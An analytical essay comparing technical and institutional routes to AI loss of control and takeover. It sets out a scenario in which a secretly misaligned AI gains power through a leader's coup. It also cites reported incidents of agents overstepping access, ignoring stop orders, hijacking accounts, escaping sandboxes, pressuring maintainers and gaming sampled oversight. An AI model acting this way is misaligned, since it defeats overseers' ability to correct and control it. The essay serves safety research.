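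The best reason to study AI-enabled power grabs and AI loss of control together is that many of the same safeguards apply to both. An audit for hidden aims could find loyalty to a chief executive or an aim that nobody intended. Some safeguards conflict, however, and the post's discussion includes a warning against reducing one risk in ways that increase the other. The safest approach is to name the two outcomes separately while studying how one could lead to the other.

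### How an AI could inherit a state

The Forethought report mentions briefly that people might attempt a coup with AI that seems loyal but is secretly misaligned. The coup could succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. This could happen in five steps:

1. A head of government obtains an AI that passes every test of loyalty but has aims of its own.
2. The leader replaces the soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order with copies of this AI.
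3. The AI carries out the coup. The leader can't easily use people to supervise it, because most people oppose what the leader is doing.
4. The AI goes on obeying while a human ruler is still useful, for instance because foreign governments expect to deal with one.
5. The leader tries to change the AI, or dies, and no other person has the power to correct it.

An AI that took the institutional route alone would have to keep ministers, police and soldiers obedient for years, and survive every change of leader. When a leader uses AI to seize or keep power, the leader does this for the AI. Turchin didn't explain why generals would go along with an AI capturing their country, but in this scenario there are no generals left to persuade. The AI also doesn't need to manipulate the leader much, because the leader already wants to remove the people who stand in the way.

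Rozenshtein warns about an AI that predicts the president's opinions, which could create a milder form of the same problem. If agencies followed its predictions on thousands of subjects and the president checked only a few, a small error in the AI's aims could become government policy without anyone noticing. The president would still have the authority to overrule the AI, but would first need to know something was wrong.

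The full sequence is most likely if the AI is misaligned but good at appearing loyal. If alignment works well, the AI stays loyal and the outcome is a dictatorship. Few leaders would trust their lives to an AI whose alignment had obviously failed. A leader would have strong reasons to test whether the AI's loyalty is real, but a leader in a hurry might not test for long.

A successful coup would be some evidence that the AI was loyal to the person who ordered it. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that if an AI could take over a country on someone's orders and then handed power back to that person, alignment would seem to be working. Another replied that a misaligned AI might do the same while it still found people useful. This led them to ask whether it would count as a human takeover if the AI was almost certain to end up in control eventually.

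Under the EU Code's definition, control is lost once the leader can no longer correct the AI, even if the leader hasn't tried to and the AI has obeyed every order. A leader could guard against this by keeping human soldiers who can switch the AI off, but those soldiers could also refuse the leader's orders.

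## What evidence would decide between the two emphases

Someone who asks whether AI safety writing should pay more attention to institutional routes and less to technical ones may want to know which route is more likely to end in loss of control, or where extra work would reduce the risk most. These questions can have different answers, and evidence that settles one may not settle the other.

### The likelier risk and the better investment

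Suppose, for illustration, that technical routes carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and institutional routes a 6% risk. Many people already work on the technical routes, so one more year of work by a research team removes only 0.5% of the technical risk. Fewer people work on the institutional routes, so the easier ideas are still available and the same amount of work removes 1% of the institutional risk.

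| | Risk now | Share of the risk that one unit of work removes | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical routes** | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| **Institutional routes** | 6% | 1% | 0.06 |

On these invented numbers, work on the institutional routes does slightly more good, although those routes are less likely to end in catastrophe. Critics of the technical emphasis can therefore make their case without showing that institutional routes are likelier, but they do have to show that work on those routes would reduce the risk. The advantage in this example disappears if a unit of institutional work removes 0.83% of the risk instead of 1%. It would also shrink as more people took up the work and used up the easy ideas, so the calculation supports moving some researchers to institutional work, but not all of them.

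### What one observation is worth

Evidence about which route is likelier should change someone's mind only as far as the two views disagree about what they expect to see. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of an observation if one view is right, divided by its probability if the other view is right:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks the main danger is twice as likely to be technical as institutional, which gives the technical view a probability of 67%. A serious incident then happens in which an AI used only access that people had given it. Suppose also that 60% of serious incidents would look like this if the institutional view were right, and 30% if the technical view were right. The incident is then twice as likely under the institutional view, which cancels the reader's initial 2 to 1 odds, so the reader should now give each view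 50%.

A second incident of the same kind would make the odds 2 to 1 for the institutional view if it were independent of the first. Two incidents caused by the same faulty product would be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

An observation that is equally likely on both views has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help decide between them, however alarming it is. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began in a hacking test, is about as likely on one view as on the other. It is a reason to worry more about AI in general, but it does little to show which route deserves more emphasis.

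### Four things to look for

The two views do differ about other observations, which researchers could collect.

| Observation | Result that favours the technical view | Result that favours the institutional view | Who could collect the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the AI got its access in serious incidents | It broke in | People had given it the access | AI companies, affected organisations and incident databases |
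| How often officials overrule AI advice | They catch most of its errors | They approve most of its errors | Ministries and armed forces, with outside auditors |
| Whether agencies can work with the AI switched off | They recover within days | They need months | The agencies themselves, in drills that auditors observe |
| Whether AI's capabilities grow faster than its authority | AI could do great harm while it still has little authority | People give AI great authority before it could have seized any | Model testers for capability, audit and purchasing offices for authority |

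Public evidence is most plentiful on access. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems misbehaving between October 2025 and March 2026. It used AI models to filter about 3.4 million posts and found 698 separate incidents. The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold over the period, while posts about such behaviour rose by only 70%.

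The incidents were sorted by type of behaviour, such as deception or power-seeking, but many can also be sorted by whether the agent already had the access it used. One agent with access to its user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user repeatedly told it to stop. Another had lost its access to the chat service Discord and took over a different agent's account to keep posting. Some cases fall in between. An agent setting up a demonstration account used stored login details to give it a paid subscription. The agent had the login details, but nobody had asked it to bypass the payment system.

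Access can also be open by accident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) compares three sets of incidents from last summer. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. Anthropic's model Claude got into the live systems of three organisations after a configuration mistake left a supposedly offline test connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately allowed internet access in tests where agents took 17 unsanctioned actions. A fair count would need separate categories for the three kinds of access. All of these incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, so it would also need incidents from other settings.

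Even a careful count of incidents could mislead. If AI systems use access that people gave them for 99% of what they do, most incidents will involve such access, even if break-ins are far more dangerous. The useful figures are how often each kind of access leads to an incident and how much harm follows. So far the harm has mostly been small. Shaffer Shane and colleagues rated each of the 698 incidents out of 9 for how clear and serious the evidence of scheming was, and only 30 scored above 6.

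Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the observatory behind this research has recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, mostly from software developers who posted about their own work. A general would be unlikely to post on X about an AI that had misjudged a battle plan, so such cases would be missing from the data on either view. Their absence therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and does little to decide between the two views.

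Having access to an inbox also doesn't give an AI authority over people, so the incidents closest to the institutional route are those where an AI tried to win approval from someone who could give it. In the highest-scoring case in *Scheming in the wild*, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In the UK institute's most serious case, an agent invented online identities to press a maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. These cases resemble pressuring an official on a small scale, but the maintainers didn't depend on the agents, so their refusals reveal little about how a ministry that depends on an AI would respond.

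### Overruling, switching off and measuring authority

A low rate of overruling could mean that the AI is usually right or that nobody is checking. Two headquarters could each receive 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and each overrule 50, or 5%. If one rejects 45 wrong recommendations and 5 good ones, it catches 90% of the errors. If the other rejects 5 wrong ones and 45 good ones, it catches only 10%.

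Auditors could tell them apart by inserting recommendations they know are wrong and making sure that any officials approve never take effect. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays. The experiments with West Point cadets also used deliberately wrong advice, but in a classroom. A test inside a working headquarters would be much better evidence of how officers treat advice when they are busy and have used the system for a year. If officials rejected the wrong recommendations, that would count against routes that depend on them trusting bad advice, but not against the route in which a leader knowingly uses AI to seize power.

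Switch-off drills are simpler. An agency could turn off its AI for a week and record how much of its normal work it completed. In 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises on a related problem, a sudden loss of control at an AI company, and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. Those exercises tested how people would respond to an emergency, but not whether a ministry could still pay pensions or an army could still plan an operation without AI.

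A drill tests whether an agency can switch the AI off, but an agency that can might still be unwilling to. Barrett and colleagues describe several reasons for this reluctance: shutting down may cost money or disrupt services, powerful investors may object, and officials may have staked their reputations on the system. A failed drill suggests that the agency depends on the AI, but this is weaker evidence for the institutional view than it appears, because an AI that had hacked its way into the agency would benefit from the same dependence.

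Comparing capability with authority is harder, since only capability has established tests. METR and other evaluators regularly measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. The closest equivalent for authority is a scale of autonomy, such as the one that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University designed and the AI Incident Database uses. At the highest of its three levels, the system acts with no human watching. At the middle level, a human can override it in real time. At the lowest, it only supplies information, and a human chooses whether to use it.

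An AI that briefs a president would get the same autonomy rating, the lowest, as a program that suggests a restaurant. A better measure of authority would record whose decisions depend on the AI's output, how many people have to carry out those decisions, and whether anyone reviews them first. If capability and authority both grow quickly, which seems quite possible, comparing them may favour neither the technical nor the institutional emphasis.

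### Warning levels from military intelligence

Some organisations already have tools for tracking loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a February report from the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts a Cold War method of spotting preparations for an attack. Analysts work out what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as massing military equipment, then look for evidence of it.

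For AI, the report lists seven warning signs:

- **Scheming:** secretly pursuing unintended aims.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people or working with other AIs to escape control.
- **Deception:** creating false beliefs in people.
- **Self-preservation:** resisting shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised acquisition of resources:** obtaining access, tools or help beyond its limits.
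- **Goal misgeneralisation:** learning the wrong aim, like the AI that ignored the coin.
- **Drift:** gradually becoming less well aligned after release.

A scale from 0 to 5 summarises the danger. At Level 0, nobody has observed any of these signs. At Level 1, they appear only in research or controlled tests. At Level 5, control has fundamentally broken down and corrective measures don't work.

All seven signs are behaviours of an AI. That suits a method designed for watching an adversary, but on an institutional route some of the most important signs are changes in the institution itself, such as a planning staff losing thirty officers or a minister ordering every base to follow the AI's allocations. A government that could no longer function without its AI might still be at Level 0 if the AI behaved well. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do warn that AI may slowly gain influence over decisions,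 and they give the example of an aid system that improves its delivery times by neglecting people who are hard to reach. But none of their seven signs measures how much authority an AI has.

Assigning a level also takes a lot of judgement. The February report did not state a current level. In August the institute put last summer's incidents at Level 2, although it identified three of the seven signs in the UK case with the invented identities. On the February scale, two signs in the same system can indicate Level 3, and three in a single case can indicate Level 4. The institute may have wanted other evidence before assigning a higher level, since the UK institute found no resulting harm. But the scale joins many of its criteria with "and/or", so two careful analysts could assign different levels to the same incident.

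### A hazard analysis that includes people

Barrett and colleagues start from the people in control. They use a method from safety engineering in which a controller gives instructions to a process and receives information about the results. An analyst asks how the controller could act unnecessarily, act at the wrong time, stop an action too early or too late, or fail to act when necessary. The analyst then looks for the causes of each failure.

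Their worked example is an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI to search chats for bomb threats. The staff check samples of its work and can change its instructions or take it out of service. In one scenario, the staff depend on the AI so heavily that they keep using its results despite repeated mistakes. In another, the AI predicts which results they will sample and behaves well only on those. For the same reason, testing officials with false recommendations works only if the AI can't tell which cases the auditors will examine.

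This analysis captures more of the institutional route than the warning levels do, because it includes what the staff are able and willing to do. But it leaves out the managers and regulators above them, human controllers who rely on AI (such as a minister who asks one AI whether another is trustworthy), and people who deliberately undermine control (such as a president planning a coup). The underlying method can represent whole chains of command, and Barrett and colleagues name AI-assisted controllers as a subject for future work. The method identifies ways to fail without estimating how likely they are, so it can't be used to decide between the two views, but it can give auditors a list of failures to count.

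### What incident databases leave out

Incident databases could provide some of those counts. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to record who developed the AI, who deployed it, whom it harmed and which systems were involved. To decide whether an event qualifies, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened without the system's action, output, omission or "delegated authority". But none of the four recorded fields shows what the AI had the right to decide or who carried out its decisions.

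The database also can't show how often officials overrule AI advice. A wrong answer that nobody relies on usually doesn't count as an incident, so the database normally has no record of an official rejecting bad advice. A ministry's growing dependence on AI wouldn't count either until it led to a specific harm or near miss.

CSET's additional fields come closer, since they record the AI's level of autonomy and whether it was in use in the public sector. But CSET applied them to only about 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, and then stopped. The written reports may still contain useful details. Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* used the database to identify six ways that deploying AI leads to harm, so researchers could probably also classify at least some incidents by route.

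The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, has proposed a common international form for reporting AI incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists the form's 29 items, of which seven are compulsory. Optional items include the AI's level of autonomy and any link to government operations or national defence. One answer to a compulsory question about the AI's role combines "overreliance and intentional misuse", so an official who trusted an AI too much and a criminal who misused one could end up in the same category. The form has no specific item for how the AI got its access or whose authority put its output into effect. Adding those two items would make it much more useful for comparing technical and institutional routes.

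Better reporting forms help only if people fill them in. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that databases built on news reports favour stories that are novel, emotional or involve measurable harm. Governments also keep many military failures secret. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers anonymity, near misses and which body should receive reports. These design choices matter especially in armed forces, where an officer who nearly approved a bad target may stay silent if the report goes straight to a commander.

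### Why past seizures of power settle little

Past seizures of state power don't help us decide between the two views. Everyone who has seized a state needed other people's help, which seems to support the institutional view, but this would be true on either view because no machine could previously act on its own. Similarly, everyone who crossed the Atlantic before 1919 went by ship, but that wasn't evidence that an aircraft couldn't cross it.

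Past coups are better evidence about how soldiers and officials respond when someone tries to take over, which is one part of the institutional route. Singh's work on coups shows how much depends on what they expect one another to do. This evidence remains relevant as long as a takeover needs people to obey, but it can't show how soon AI might remove that need.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use the analogy of the Soviet Union, where citizens gradually gave up control to a political system that its leaders came to maintain mainly for its own sake. The comparison shows that an institution can stop serving the purposes of the people who supported it. But Soviet rule still depended on people. When hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, it failed partly because key units would not storm the Russian parliament building. A state that replaced such units with machines could lose this protection,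 and the Soviet case can't show how likely that is.

### Safeguards that help on both routes

Some work would be worthwhile whichever view is right. To return to the invented risks of 10% and 6%, suppose that a unit of work on a shared safeguard removes 0.4% of each. The total reduction is 0.04 plus 0.024, or 0.064 percentage points. That is more than either specialised project achieved, although the shared safeguard is less effective on each route. (The sum treats the two risks as separate, with no catastrophe counted twice.)

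Monitoring is a good candidate for a measure that would help on both the technical and institutional routes. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time in any of last summer's three sets of incidents. Records that an AI can't alter would help engineers trace a break-in and help auditors find out which government decisions came from an AI's advice. Limiting each system to the access it needs would also help on both routes, because the system would have less power to misuse and fewer ways into other systems.

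A rehearsed shutdown would serve a different purpose on each route. Engineers facing an escaped AI need to find and stop every copy, while a ministry that distrusts its AI adviser needs staff who can take over the work. Independent tests for hidden aims would also help in both cases.

Drawing on safety engineering, Barrett and colleagues also point out that controls often decay when nothing has gone wrong for a while. They recommend regular audits and a formal review of changes to a system. Moving thirty of a headquarters' planners to other jobs should count as such a change, as much as installing a new model.

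Other safeguards help mainly on one route. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder to build a pathogen but does little to stop an AI from misleading a president. Requiring several officials to approve the use of force restrains a president, but not an AI that has built its own weapons. These specialised measures are worth having, partly because shared safeguards can fail on both routes at once. If the same monitoring system protects a company's servers and a ministry's decisions, an AI that learns to evade it becomes harder to stop in both places.
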